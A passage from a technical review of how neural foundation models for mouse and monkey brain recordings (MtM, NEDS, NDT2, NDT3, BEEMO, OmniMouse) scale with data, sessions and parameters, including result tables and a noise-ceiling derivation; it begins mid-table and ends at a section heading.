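| Random neurons | 1.04 | −0.21 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| The future | 0.44 | 0.48 | −0.36 | 0.23 |
| Part of a region, predicted from itself | −9.86 | −2.97 | 0.32 | −9.06 |
| Part of a region, predicted from others | 0.92 | 0.01 | −0.58 | 0.90 |
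| All except random time steps (MtM) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

Models trained on one scheme often did worse on another than simply predicting the average rate. The model trained on a mixture of schemes was best or close to best on everything, and it forecast better than the model trained only on forecasting.

For the scaling test, MtM was pretrained on 34 mice and fine-tuned on each of five others. Compared with training on the new session alone, pretraining raised co-smoothing from 1.00 to 1.11 bits per spike and forecasting from 0.28 to 0.46. Decoding barely changed, with accuracy on the mouse's choice rising from 0.85 to 0.88 and R² for whisker movement from 0.67 to 0.68.

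MtM improved with each increase in pretraining sessions, from 1 to 10 to 34, on every measure except choice, which leveled off at 10. The model that hid random time steps leveled off at 10 sessions on everything except forecasting. Performance can therefore level off because of the training task, even when more recordings could still help a model trained on a different task. But three session counts and five test animals are weak evidence for a trend, and a later reanalysis of an MtM-type model, discussed below, raises doubts about what the added sessions contributed.

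### NEDS

*Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces NEDS, the successor to MtM, which adds behavioral data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues pretrained NEDS on 74 sessions from 73 mice and kept ten other mice for testing. The behavioral data were wheel speed, whisker movement, the mouse's choice, and the "block", meaning whether the stimulus was currently more likely to appear on the left, more likely to appear on the right, or equally likely to appear on either side.

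NEDS also alternates between four masking schemes during training. It hides all the neural activity and predicts it from behavior (encoding), hides all the behavior and predicts it from neural activity (decoding), hides random tokens within one of the two, or hides random tokens across both. The same trained network can then encode or decode, depending on which input the user leaves out.

The ten test mice were new to the pretrained model, but it did not have to read them cold. The researchers fine-tuned it on 70 percent of each mouse's trials, used 10 percent for validation, and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. They compared it with models trained only on the test mouse's own session, in two sizes:

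| Task | 1 session, 3 million parameters | 1 session, 12 million | 74 sessions, 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity from behavior (bits per spike) | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Choice (accuracy) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Block (accuracy) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Wheel speed (R², average trial removed) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Whisker movement (R², average trial removed) | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

With one session, the larger model overfit and did worse than the smaller one on most tasks. With 74 sessions, it did better than either single-session model on all of them. This fits the idea that extra capacity helps only with extra data, but the experiment didn't include a small model trained on 74 sessions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the larger network. It also didn't include any number of sessions between 1 and 74, so how performance changes over that range is unknown.

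The gain in predicting activity is also less certain than it looks. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues removed the embeddings that mark time and data type from the single-session model. Its score rose from 0.20 to 0.25, most of the way to the pretrained model's 0.27, but the model got worse at decoding movement. They caution that single-session results are sensitive to settings and random seeds, which is another reason to be careful with the single-session baseline.

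NEDS decoded better than POYO+ and NDT2 when all three were pretrained on the same sessions. It beat POYO+ by a wide margin on wheel speed (0.64 against 0.51) but by a negligible one on choice (0.91 against 0.90). For the block, a linear model trained on many sessions scored 0.84, only 0.02 below NEDS.

The pretraining set was small, at about 14 hours of trials. Each of its 27,380 neurons belongs to a single session, with about 11 minutes of trials on average, so the set contains about 5,000 neuron-hours. The paper's figure of roughly 400,000 comes from multiplying all the neurons by all 14 hours.

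Andre and colleagues later rebuilt NEDS for their benchmark, which has 126 mice for pretraining and 13 for testing, and could not reproduce its results. Pretraining went well, but the fine-tuned models did much worse on test data than on validation data. Their test had shorter time windows and more behaviors to decode than the original, and its test trials all came from the end of the session. The failure therefore suggests that the gains depend on the setup, but it doesn't refute the original result.

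MtM had mixed results on the benchmark. It scored 0.46 bits per spike on co-smoothing, compared with 0.42 for the best model trained on single sessions, but on forecasting it scored 0.29, compared with 0.34. At decoding, it ranked slightly below a small convolutional network tuned separately for each session. POYO+, which was pretrained on decoding, ranked first. Pretraining on many animals seems to help most when the pretraining task resembles the final one.

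### What the embeddings reveal about brain regions

NEDS has a row of input weights and a row of output weights for each neuron, which together serve as the neuron's identity embedding. The training data does not include the neurons' locations, but a linear classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on these embeddings identified which of five brain regions a neuron was in with 83 percent accuracy. Accuracy was lower with embeddings from models trained on single sessions.

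This suggests that neurons in different regions relate to behavior and to one another in recognizably different ways. But the classifier was trained and tested on neurons pooled from the same ten mice, so it could learn what each region looks like in those particular recordings. Andre and colleagues ran a harder test, training a classifier on one group of mice and using it to sort neurons from new mice into ten broad regions. They used the F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications on a scale from 0 to 1. MtM's embeddings scored 0.14 to 0.16. A plain histogram of the gaps between each neuron's spikes scored 0.26 to 0.52, and NuCLR, a method designed to produce comparable embeddings across animals, scored 0.65.

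This test was not run on NEDS, but NEDS learns its neuron weights in much the same way as MtM. One likely reason for the low scores is that each new session's weights start from random values and only have to work with the shared network. Nothing forces similar neurons in different mice to end up with similar weights.

### The noise ceiling

Single-trial correlations tend to look low. OmniMouse's best scores for neural activity, for example, are between 0.25 and 0.37. Even a perfect model wouldn't score 1, because a neuron responds differently each time the animal sees the same thing.

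To find the best possible score, split a neuron's response y into two parts, y = s + e. The signal s is the average response for a given set of model inputs, and the noise e is whatever remains. By this definition, the noise averages zero for every input, so it is uncorrelated with the signal and with any prediction p that a model could compute from those inputs. Two things follow. The variance of y is the sum of the signal variance σs² and the noise variance σe², and the covariance of p with y equals its covariance with s alone. Dividing that covariance by the standard deviations of p and y gives

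corr(p, y) = corr(p, s) × √(σs² / (σs² + σe²))

The correlation with the signal can't exceed 1, so the noise ceiling, the highest score any model can reach, is the square root.

If the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 4, the ceiling is √(1/5), or 0.447. A model that scores only 0.36 still has a correlation of 0.36/0.447, or about 0.80, with the signal.

For stimulus encoding, researchers can estimate the ceiling by showing the same video many times. The variance across repeats is the noise variance, and subtracting it from the total variance gives the signal variance. Averaging ten repeats before scoring would cut the noise variance from 4 to 0.4 and raise the ceiling to 0.85. The same model would then score 0.68, so single-trial and trial-averaged correlations should not be compared directly.

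The ceiling also changes how a scaling curve looks. Suppose that each fourfold increase in data halves the gap between the model's correlation with the signal and 1:

| Data | Correlation with the signal | Single-trial score | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.80 | 0.358 | |
| 4× | 0.90 | 0.402 | 0.045 |
| 16× | 0.95 | 0.425 | 0.022 |
| 64× | 0.975 | 0.436 | 0.011 |

The last step adds only 0.011, which would be hard to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. It closes 2 percent of the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1, but half of the remaining gap to the ceiling. The ceiling plays the same role here as the loss floor E in the scaling formula.

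For forecasting and co-smoothing, it is hard to check whether a flat curve has reached its ceiling. An experimenter can replay a video but can't put the rest of the brain back into the same state, so there are no true repeats for measuring the noise.

The ceiling also depends on the model's inputs, because noise means whatever those inputs can't predict. In the example, suppose 1.5 of the 4 units of noise variance come from changes in arousal that affect many neurons together. A model given only the video can't predict this variance, but one also given the activity of enough other neurons can, so the signal variance rises to 2.5, the noise variance falls to 2.5, and the ceiling rises from 0.45 to 0.71. Past activity can also help, since a neuron's recent firing carries information about the animal's current state.

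Measured scores rise with extra inputs. When Willeke and colleagues gave the 80-million-parameter OmniMouse the video as well as past activity, its correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Adding the video to the activity of 256 other neurons raised it from 0.29 to 0.37. In NEDS, wheel speed alone predicted neural activity at 0.12 bits per spike, and all four behavioral and task variables together reached 0.27. Their separate scores add up to 0.39, so the information they provide overlaps. A model can therefore be close to its ceiling when given only the video and still have plenty of room to improve when also given the activity of other neurons. This may be one reason OmniMouse's tasks scale differently.

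## Adding hours and subjects in motor cortex

Researchers can try to improve a movement decoder by adding data from other sessions with the same subject, from other subjects, or from other tasks. Each step adds more data, but of less relevance. In two sets of experiments with NDT2 and NDT3, which both read patches of channels, researchers measured how far the extra data makes up for being less relevant.

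### What other sessions, subjects and tasks are worth

For NDT2, Ye and colleagues used a public dataset from two monkeys, Indy and Loco, that reached for random targets on a screen. The dataset has 47 sessions, with about 20,000 seconds of recording per monkey, and the researchers cut the recordings into one-second trials. They chose five of Indy's sessions as target sessions and gave the model 300 trials, or five minutes, from each. Before that, they pretrained it on about 20,000 trials from one of three sources: Indy's other sessions, Loco's sessions, or other reaching experiments.

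All three sources improved the decoding of hand velocity. With raw channels, Indy's other sessions helped most and raised R² above 0.7. With spike-sorted units, Loco's sessions worked as well as Indy's own. Sorting probably removes much of what Indy's sessions had in common, because sorted units, unlike raw channels, don't keep their order from day to day.

Ye and colleagues then reduced the target data to 100 trials and varied the amount of pretraining data. For comparison, they trained models from scratch on different numbers of trials from the target session. At predicting hidden spikes, the best model pretrained on Indy's other sessions did about as well as a model trained from scratch on 1,000 trials. Models pretrained on Loco or on other tasks never did better than one trained from scratch on 400 trials. The largest model pretrained on other tasks matched a from-scratch model trained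 on about 300 trials at predicting spikes, but one trained on about 800 at decoding velocity.

The curves for the three sources had different slopes, which suggests that less relevant data has a smaller exponent b in the scaling formula, and not just a larger constant B. If so, no fixed number of less relevant trials can replace one more relevant trial. Suppose the reducible loss falls as 1/D^0.2 with trials from the target session and as 1/D^0.1 with trials from other sessions. Matching the effect of doubling the target-session trials then takes four times as many trials from other sessions, and matching a tenfold increase takes a hundred times as many.

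*[Scale] In-session vs multi-session*, an informal log from NDT2's development, gives rough estimates of how much data from other sessions it takes to match data from the target session when predicting Indy's spikes. With raw channels, matching 200 or 400 trials from the target session took about four times as much data from other sessions. But 18,000 trials from other sessions, some from adjacent days, did not quite match 1,600 from the target session, so matching those would take more than 11 times as much data. With sorted units, using sixteen times as many trials from other sessions helped only about as much as doubling the target session's data.

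In the same sweep, Indy's other sessions still helped when the channels were in a different random order in each session, but the gains leveled off much earlier. Gains from Loco's data leveled off sooner still, with 100 target trials plus Loco's data working about as well as 200 target trials alone. These readings are rough, and according to the log, one other animal is too few to support conclusions about subjects. They do suggest that channel order accounts for much of the difference between adding another day and adding another monkey.

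Pretraining also helped less as the target session grew. For spike prediction, pretrained models and models trained from scratch performed similarly once the session reached about 3,000 trials, or 50 minutes of recording. Pretraining did not hurt performance with less data.

The human results were more mixed. Two people with spinal cord injuries attempted to move a cursor, and a model pretrained on all the human data decoded their intended velocity with R² scores of 0.50 and 0.52. Leaving out the other participants' data lowered these scores by less than 0.02. Leaving out recordings of a different task, in which participants controlled the cursor through the implant, lowered them by 0.06 and 0.02. Every model pretrained with monkey data scored below the all-human model, between 0.44 and 0.49. Some of these differences are within the error bars, but they are the first sign in this work that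 broader pretraining can hurt.

Good scores on recorded data also didn't guarantee good cursor control. In pilot trials with a third participant, a simple linear decoder calibrated that day gave the fastest cursor movements, although linear decoders had done very poorly on the other two participants' recorded data.

### From 1.5 to 2,000 hours

*A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (preprint, February 2025) describes NDT3, which used about ten times as much data as earlier models of this kind. The recordings came from more than 30 monkeys and, according to the paper's conference slides, six people. The team pretrained models on 1.5, 25, 70, 200 and 2,000 hours of data, with each set containing all the smaller ones. The models had either 45 million or 350 million parameters. Training the smaller model on 200 hours of data took 480 A100 GPU-hours, and training the larger one on 2,000 hours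 took 20,000.

The team first tested the models on reaches that came mostly from one monkey. Every pretraining set included 1.5 hours from the test sessions, separate from the test data. Adding 200 hours from at least ten other monkeys did not improve performance, but there was a small improvement when the team instead added 200 hours from the test monkey, recorded in separate experiments with similar behavior.

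Data from other animals can improve a model when there is very little target data and still not help when there is enough. This would explain the apparent conflict with the NDT2 result, in which Loco's data clearly helped to decode Indy's movements. Indy's target sessions had five minutes of data each, while this monkey had an hour and a half.

With 2,000 hours of pretraining, the 45-million-parameter model did worse on these reaches than with 200 hours. This suggests that dissimilar recordings interfered with the task. The 350-million-parameter model avoided the decline, but it did no better than the model with 200 hours from the test monkey.

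### Thirty-one evaluation settings

One monkey is a narrow test, so the team also fine-tuned the models on eight other datasets. In the four monkey datasets, the animals balanced an unstable virtual cursor, moved their fingers, reached for random targets, or reached for and grasped objects. In the four human datasets, participants attempted to grip with a set force, move and click a cursor, move two cursors with both hands, or control a robot arm with seven dimensions of movement. None of these monkeys were in the pretraining data. The 2,000-hour set included participants from three of the human datasets, but this gave the models no visible advantage.

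By fine-tuning on different fractions of each dataset, the team produced 31 evaluation settings, for which it trained more than 2,000 models. On average, NDT3 without pretraining already beat NDT2 and a Wiener filter, the standard linear decoder. Pretraining on just 1.5 hours improved it further, and the average for the 45-million-parameter model was higher again with 200 hours. The remaining comparisons show what happened when the team increased data, parameters or both:

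| Change | Average score | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 2,000 hours, with 45 million parameters | No gain | No |
| 45 to 350 million parameters, with 200 hours | No clear difference | No |
| 45 to 350 million parameters, with 2,000 hours | Higher | Yes |
| 200 to 2,000 hours, with 350 million parameters | Higher | No |
| Both increases together | Higher | Yes |

The smaller model had too few parameters for 2,000 hours of data, since adding parameters helped and adding data had not. It is much less certain that the extra 1,800 hours helped the larger model. Its average score was higher than with 200 hours, but the difference could be due to chance.

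The statistics are also weaker than they look. The appendix gives the significance threshold as p < 0.06, slightly looser than the usual 0.05. The 31 settings are not independent, because the smaller versions of each dataset are random samples of the full one. The NDT3 paper suggests that 31 settings may be too few to separate the models, most of which were statistically indistinguishable.

In their conference poster, *Neural Data Transformer 3*, Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues conclude that more scaling may improve some tasks but will require larger models. The balancing and two-cursor tasks improved most clearly with more pretraining data, while random-target reaching, finger movement, grasping objects and the robot arm showed little or no trend. Results for clicking and grip force varied widely, and the largest model did especially badly on them with only a few minutes of fine-tuning data.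 On a ninth dataset, in which a person attempted to write letters by hand, pretraining seemed to worsen results.

Once the target task had 1.5 hours of its own data, pretrained models also did no better than models trained from scratch, even though scores kept rising as the team added more target data. A laboratory could therefore match the benefit of pretraining on 2,000 hours of other people's recordings by collecting a few sessions of its own.

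NDT3 learns to predict both neural activity and behavior. To separate their effects, the team pretrained 45-million-parameter models on up to 200 hours of neural activity alone, then fine-tuned them to decode the balancing task. Their spike predictions kept improving with more pretraining, but their decoding stopped improving after 25 hours. When pretraining also included behavior, decoding kept improving up to 200 hours, and spike predictions were better too. Much of NDT3's scaling on this task therefore depended on learning from recorded movements.

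### Sensor variability

The NDT3 team uses "sensor variability" to mean that the same input channel carries signals from different neurons in different recordings. The problem is worst between subjects, but it also occurs within one. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* reports recordings from six monkeys with fixed electrode arrays, each over about 30 to 100 days. The recorded neurons changed substantially, while the monkeys' movements stayed much the same.

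To see how much this limits NDT3, the team returned to the random-target dataset. They gave the model one minute of data from a test session and added recordings either from the same monkey's other sessions or from the other monkey. Even after pretraining on thousands of hours, the same monkey's sessions still helped a great deal. The other monkey's sessions helped only models trained from scratch. With that data, those models at best scored slightly below the pretrained ones, whose scores stayed flat as it was added, apparently because they had already learned what was useful in that data during pretraining.

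Data from different monkeys differs in many ways, including the neurons recorded, the electrode positions and how the animals move. To isolate the effect of channel order, the team used sessions from only one monkey and changed the order of the channels in the test session, which left the neurons and behavior the same. After a full shuffle, the other sessions helped no more than sessions from a different monkey.

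A much smaller change also reduced the benefit to the cross-subject level. Each NDT3 token covers 32 channels, and the team shifted every channel by 16 places, so that each token held half of one original patch and half of the next. When they instead kept the patches intact and shuffled only the order of the tokens, the models recovered part of the benefit.

The difference probably arises because each position within a token has its own input weights, as each row did in NDT1. Token order is easier to relearn because a 96-channel array has only three tokens per time step, which the model distinguishes by a learned position embedding.

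In these tests, changing the channel order was enough to make a subject's own data as useless as another subject's. A model unaffected by channel order still might not gain much from other subjects, because their neurons would be different.

### Output stereotypy

Motor experiments often consist of a few movements repeated many times. The NDT3 team called this "output stereotypy" and suspected that models would learn to recognize the repeated movements without learning how neural activity relates to movement in general.

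In one test, a monkey pushed against a fixed handle to move a cursor in one of eight directions. NDT3 trained on three of the directions and was then tested on the other five. Without pretraining, it decoded each unfamiliar push as one of the trained directions. With 2,000 hours of pretraining, it did slightly better on directions between the trained ones but still failed on those outside their range.

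A much simpler decoder got the directions roughly right, though its predictions were poor in detail. It used principal component analysis to reduce the 96 channels to ten dimensions that captured most of the variation, then linear discriminant analysis to find the two dimensions that best separated the three trained directions. In those two dimensions, activity for the unseen directions also fell in the correct order around a circle, and a Wiener filter could turn it into cursor movement.

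This decoder had an advantage because the discriminant analysis used labels for the three trained directions. The team argues that this doesn't matter, because NDT3 easily distinguished those directions. In follow-up tests on two monkeys, a Wiener filter that read all the channels directly also failed on unseen directions. The linear filter alone therefore can't explain the improvement, which seems to come from reducing the activity to a plane first.

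NDT3's failure makes sense given its training loss. If the data contains only three movements, a model can score almost perfectly by identifying which one is under way and reproducing it. Learning a continuous relationship between activity and angle would not lower the loss much further. Adding hours of equally repetitive data doesn't change this, but a smaller amount of varied movement might.

### Where pretraining helped

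Pretraining helped most on new tasks with little data, and the gains persisted when conditions changed. The team fine-tuned models on one block of cursor data and tested them on a block recorded an hour apart, when the channels' firing rates had changed. They also changed one monkey's starting hand position and attached a spring to the device that another monkey moved with its fingers. In all three cases, models that did better under the original conditions tended to do better under the new ones.

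Pretraining also made models less dependent on the structure of a trial. A decoder trained on cut trials can learn, for example, that the hand never moves in the first few hundred milliseconds, which doesn't help someone who uses a prosthesis all day. Models trained from scratch on cut trials scored below zero on continuous data. The largest pretrained model scored only slightly lower when fine-tuned on the same cut trials than when fine-tuned on continuous data.

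Pretraining also improved some decoding outside motor cortex. It clearly helped with somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position and works closely with motor cortex. It also helped decode eye movements from two visual and eye-movement areas. The eye-movement result could mean that NDT3 had learned something general about neural activity, but the data had only four conditions, and the team warns that the model may just have been good at telling those conditions apart.

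### Limits of the data or limits of the method

The NDT3 team leaves two explanations open for why scaling stalled. Each recording may have so many peculiarities that a model can learn only a few common features from other recordings. The cause may instead be the transformer's design, its training settings, or the lack of an additional training stage between pretraining and use. The abstract of *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, in both the preprint and the version NeurIPS published later in 2025, concludes that scaling this kind of transformer "seems unlikely to resolve limitations stemming from sensor variability and output stereotypy".

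The shuffling test is direct evidence against the method, since the shuffled recordings contained the same information as the originals. Several newer models avoid this weakness. *SPINT* (2025) introduces a transformer that reads neurons as an unordered set, so shuffling them has no effect. The model decoded new days better when trained on more days, and best when trained on all the available data. However, each of the three datasets came from a single subject, so this is evidence only about adding sessions from the same subject.

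*A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports a more favorable trend across subjects for Spikachu, a network whose artificial neurons communicate in spikes. Pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Spikachu beat versions trained from scratch on single sessions, and their lead grew with the amount of pretraining data, including when the test subject was new. These results show that Spikachu benefits from more data, but they don't show whether it beats the best single-session decoder.

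Speech decoding is another positive case. *Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* trained one network on the two largest datasets of attempted speech from implanted electrodes. Each day and each dataset had its own linear transformation that mapped the activity into a common space, like the stitching layers that did poorly with NDT1. The joint model matched or beat models trained on one participant. Such layers may be easier to fit on speech datasets because they contain a wide range of sounds, but two datasets are too few to show what adding more would do.

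Giving a model the locations of its electrodes can also help. In *Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces*, Tang, Spalding and Cogan (2026) pretrained a model called MAPA on 27.9 hours of electrical recordings from seven people who were watching movies. They labeled each electrode contact with its brain region and its position along the array. They then trained a simple readout on one person and tested it on others, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MAPA scored 0.608, compared with 0.587 for the same readout without pretraining. When they removed both the region and position labels, the pretrained model scored lower than the readout without pretraining.

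This lesson may not carry over fully to single neurons. MAPA's contacts measure the combined activity of many cells, which depends strongly on the brain region. The two neurons in the toy example, one for leftward and one for rightward movement, could be next to each other, so their positions would not show which was which.

### Stronger baselines and behavior without neurons

*Scaling Neural Motor Decoding via Decoupled Behavioral Pretraining* (2026) gives more reason for caution about the gains from pooled recordings. Lachi, Arora and colleagues pretrained POYO and NDT*, a version of NDT1 modified to combine sessions, on up to 105 sessions of monkeys reaching from a central point to surrounding targets. They then fine-tuned the models on 23 sessions from other monkeys. As a baseline, they trained a GRU, an older type of recurrent network, on each test session alone. They also built BEEMO,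 which adds about 6.5 hours of movement recordings without neural data to either model's pretraining. The scores are R².

| Decoder | Center-out reaching | Random-target reaching | Wrist force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, one session | 0.910 | 0.784 | 0.789 |
| POYO, one session | 0.844 | 0.722 | 0.697 |
| POYO, pretrained | 0.897 | 0.750 | 0.724 |
| POYO, pretrained with extra behavior (BEEMO) | 0.903 | 0.761 | 0.736 |
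| NDT*, one session | 0.883 | 0.769 | 0.775 |
| NDT*, pretrained | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.777 |
| NDT*, pretrained with extra behavior (BEEMO) | 0.903 | 0.773 | 0.780 |

Pretraining improved POYO on all three tasks, but a GRU trained on each test session alone beat every pretrained model. The GRU had a large tuning advantage, because Lachi and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for it on each test session and used one fixed combination for the pretrained models. A model that works without such a search may still be preferable for a patient who needs a decoder the same day. However, a pretrained model's improvement over the same network trained from scratch is imperfect evidence about scaling, because it can partly reflect a weak baseline.

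The extra movement data raised scores by only 0.002 to 0.013, but collecting it is far cheaper than recording neurons. On the two tasks that were not in the neural pretraining data, BEEMO trained on 32 neural sessions (about seven hours) matched the original models trained on all 105. Matching the movement data to the task also mattered. For NDT* on the wrist task, 6.5 hours of reaching movements made no significant difference, but adding 2.5 hours of wrist movements did help.

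Lachi and colleagues then left out neural pretraining. They used only behavioral data to pretrain the part of the network that predicts movement, then attached an untrained neural encoder and fitted it with data from the test session. The POYO version matched, and sometimes beat, an ordinary POYO pretrained on 32 sessions of neural recordings. This fits NDT3's results on the balancing task, where decoding leveled off early unless pretraining included behavior. Part of the rise in a motor decoding curve may therefore come from learning how arms move, which a model can do without neural data.

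## Adding sessions and parameters in mouse visual cortex

A movement decoder takes neural activity as its input, so each new subject gives it an unfamiliar set of inputs. Models of visual cortex can avoid this problem because their main input can be the video shown to the animal. Researchers can show the same kinds of video to any number of mice, and one network can process the videos for all of them. Only the last step, which predicts each neuron's activity from the processed video, has to differ between mice.

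### A shared core with small readouts

Vision researchers have divided their models this way since about 2016. A shared core turns the video into features, such as edges that move in a certain direction. Each neuron has a small readout that combines those features into a prediction of its activity. Neurons in different mice that respond to similar things all help train the same core. The weights in a neuron's readout serve as its identity embedding.

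Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained such a model on eight mice and adapted it to new ones. It has four modules. Because mice move their eyes and their position varies, a perspective module uses eye tracking and the geometry of the monitor to estimate the image that reached the retina. A modulation module turns running speed and pupil size into a signal about the animal's arousal. The core combines these two inputs, applies filters that slide over space and time, and passes the results through recurrent cells that retain information from earlier frames. It produces 512 maps of the scene, one for each feature.

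The readout assigns each neuron a position on these maps and computes

r = exp(h · w + b)

Here r is the predicted activity, h contains the 512 feature values at the neuron's position, w contains the neuron's 512 weights, and b sets its baseline. The exponential keeps the prediction positive. Reading from a single position makes biological sense because a neuron in visual cortex responds mainly to one small part of the scene. It also limits the readout to 515 numbers per neuron, made up of the 512 weights, b and the two coordinates of the position.

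This core uses recurrent cells rather than a transformer. When Wang and colleagues added attention to the cells, accuracy hardly changed with a full recording and fell with only four minutes of data. Removing the perspective or modulation module lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 percent. The choice of loss function mattered more, with Poisson loss outperforming squared error by about 10 percent. The recurrent cells may account for much of the performance of models like this. In *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) probed a leading model that has a similar sequence of stages and found a jump in capability between its feedforward filters and its recurrent stage.

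### Adapting the core to new mice

Wang and colleagues trained the core on microscope recordings of about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas, made while eight mice were shown more than 900 minutes of natural video. They then froze the core and fitted the other three modules to four new mice, each with 8,000 to 10,000 recorded neurons. They used seven amounts of data per mouse, from 4 to 76 minutes. As a control, they trained all four modules from scratch on the same recordings.

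Their scores are on a different scale from OmniMouse's. They averaged the recorded responses over repeats of the same video, correlated this average with the prediction, and divided the result by an estimate of the noise ceiling. In the worked example from the section on scoring, a model with a single-trial correlation of 0.36 would score about 0.80 on this scale.

Models trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes of recording before all four mice scored above 0.65, while models with the pretrained core needed less than 30. Pretraining therefore saved at least half an hour per mouse. The core itself required 15 hours of recording from the original eight mice, so a laboratory working alone would need to adapt it to about 30 mice to recover that time. Other laboratories can reuse the core without repeating those recordings.

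The advantage extended to stimuli that were not used to train either the core or the readouts: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, drifting noise and fields of moving dots. On the striped patches, the adapted models scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. This is good evidence that the core had learned how the visual cortex processes images in general, since a model that had learned only the statistics of natural video would have predicted responses to the stripes poorly.

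In a more detailed test, Wang and colleagues compared the preferred orientations of real neurons with those of their simulated counterparts. They trained the model's readouts for about 30,000 neurons from three new mice on natural video, and measured each neuron's preferred orientation from both the animal's and the model's responses to drifting noise. The two measurements differed by a median of 4 degrees among the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest tuning in the model, and by 7 degrees among the top 43 percent.

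Pretraining is most useful when an experiment can't be extended. The MICrONS team had to record 14 scans of its mouse in as short a period as possible, before other researchers sliced and imaged the brain tissue. Each scan provided an average of only 42 minutes of training data. Models trained on a single scan had median scores between 0.48 and 0.65, and the pretrained core raised them to between 0.58 and 0.76.

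In the MICrONS data, the readout weights also carry information about anatomy. From a neuron's 512 weights, simple classifiers identified which of four visual areas it was in with 68 percent accuracy (chance is 25 percent) and which of 11 cell types it belonged to with 32 percent accuracy (chance is 9 percent). Because the core was frozen, each weight refers to the same feature in every scan. A neuron that appeared in two scans had more similar weights in both than two neighboring neurons did. The MICrONS classifiers were trained and tested on one animal, so they don't show that the weights can be compared between mice. MtM's embeddings, by comparison, were of little use for sorting neurons from new mice.

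The curves show how accuracy rises with minutes of data from the new mouse. The core, however, was trained on either eight other mice or none, so the study doesn't show how accuracy scales with the number of mice, including whether two would have been enough or eighty would have helped much more.

### The OmniMouse experiments

OmniMouse fills this gap with 323 sessions from 73 mice. Willeke and colleagues count 3.1 million neurons, and the Enigma Project, the Stanford effort behind the model, gives the same figure on its model card for *OmniMouse-80M*. This count probably includes some neurons more than once. Some scans had imaging planes only 5 micrometers apart, close enough for several planes to pass through the same cell, and the laboratory scanned many mice repeatedly.

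The recordings come from several projects with different aims. Enigma's *Subsets and references* lists two earlier studies that contributed 75 sessions each, one from 12 mice and the other from 14. Across the full dataset, ten mice account for more than 100 sessions. The number of mice therefore grows only ninefold as the dataset grows 40-fold, from 8 to 323 sessions.

To measure the effect of data, Willeke and colleagues built nested sets of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 323 sessions, each containing all the smaller ones. They trained models with 5, 20 and 80 million parameters on every set. To measure the effect of size, they trained five models with 1 to 300 million parameters on the full dataset. (These sizes leave out the neuron-specific parameters.)

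All the models were given the same test on seven mice from Sensorium, two public competitions to predict activity in mouse visual cortex. The 2022 competition used seven mice and still images, and entrants had to predict each neuron's response over the half second starting just after an image appeared. The 2023 competition used ten mice and video clips of 8 to 11 seconds, with a second track for unfamiliar stimuli such as flashing dots and drifting noise. In each competition, the organizers published complete recordings from five mice and withheld test responses from the others. The OmniMouse evaluation used the five mice with complete recordings from 2023 and the two mice whose test responses were withheld in 2022. The smallest training set combined recordings from these seven mice with one session from the MICrONS mouse, which was used only for training.

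Every training set includes other recordings from the same seven mice. The curves therefore measure how much additional sessions improve predictions for mice already in the training data, whereas Wang and colleagues tested adaptation to new mice.

Willeke and colleagues avoided the learning-rate problem that distorted the results of Kaplan and colleagues. They trained each model for at least 250,000 steps at a constant learning rate and saved a copy every 20,000 steps. They then trained each copy for another 10,000 steps while lowering the rate to nearly zero, so every point on their curves comes from a model that completed its learning-rate schedule.

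### What larger models gained

The table shows final scores on the seven evaluation mice, as single-trial correlations. The first row uses the smallest dataset, and the others use all 323 sessions.

| Model | Forecasting | Forecasting with video | From 256 other neurons | From 256 neurons and video | Gaze | Pupil size | Running speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5M, 8 sessions | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
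| 1M | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 5M | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 20M | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 80M | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 300M | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Scores rose with model size up to 80 million parameters and hardly changed after that. At 300 million, the loss on the neural tasks leveled off or began to rise, a sign of overfitting. The Enigma Project released all five sizes and calls the 80-million-parameter version its flagship.

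Even the smallest model did well on most neural tasks, reaching more than 90 percent of the best score when given the video as input. The exception was forecasting from past activity alone, where larger models raised the score from 0.18 to 0.25, perhaps because forecasting requires a model to extract more from subtle patterns across many neurons. Surprisingly, one second of past activity predicted the next second about as well as the video did.

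In language modeling, increasing model size often helps most on hard problems. Willeke and colleagues looked for the same pattern by making their tasks harder, giving the models a shorter stretch of past activity or fewer visible neurons. Scores fell as the tasks became harder, but increasing model size helped no more on the hard versions than on the easy ones.

Behavior decoding benefited most from size. The average score for gaze, pupil size and running speed rose from 0.69 with 5 million parameters to 0.77 with 80 million. Willeke and colleagues compare the smooth improvement with computation to classic scaling laws. However, about three quarters of the gain comes from running speed, and most of that comes from the step between 5 and 20 million parameters, where the running-speed score rises from 0.57 to 0.73. The parameter count alone describes this step poorly, because the two models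 have the same number of layers but the larger one represents each token with 512 numbers instead of 256. Adding layers without widening them, from 1 to 5 million parameters, had raised the score by only 0.02.

### What more sessions gained

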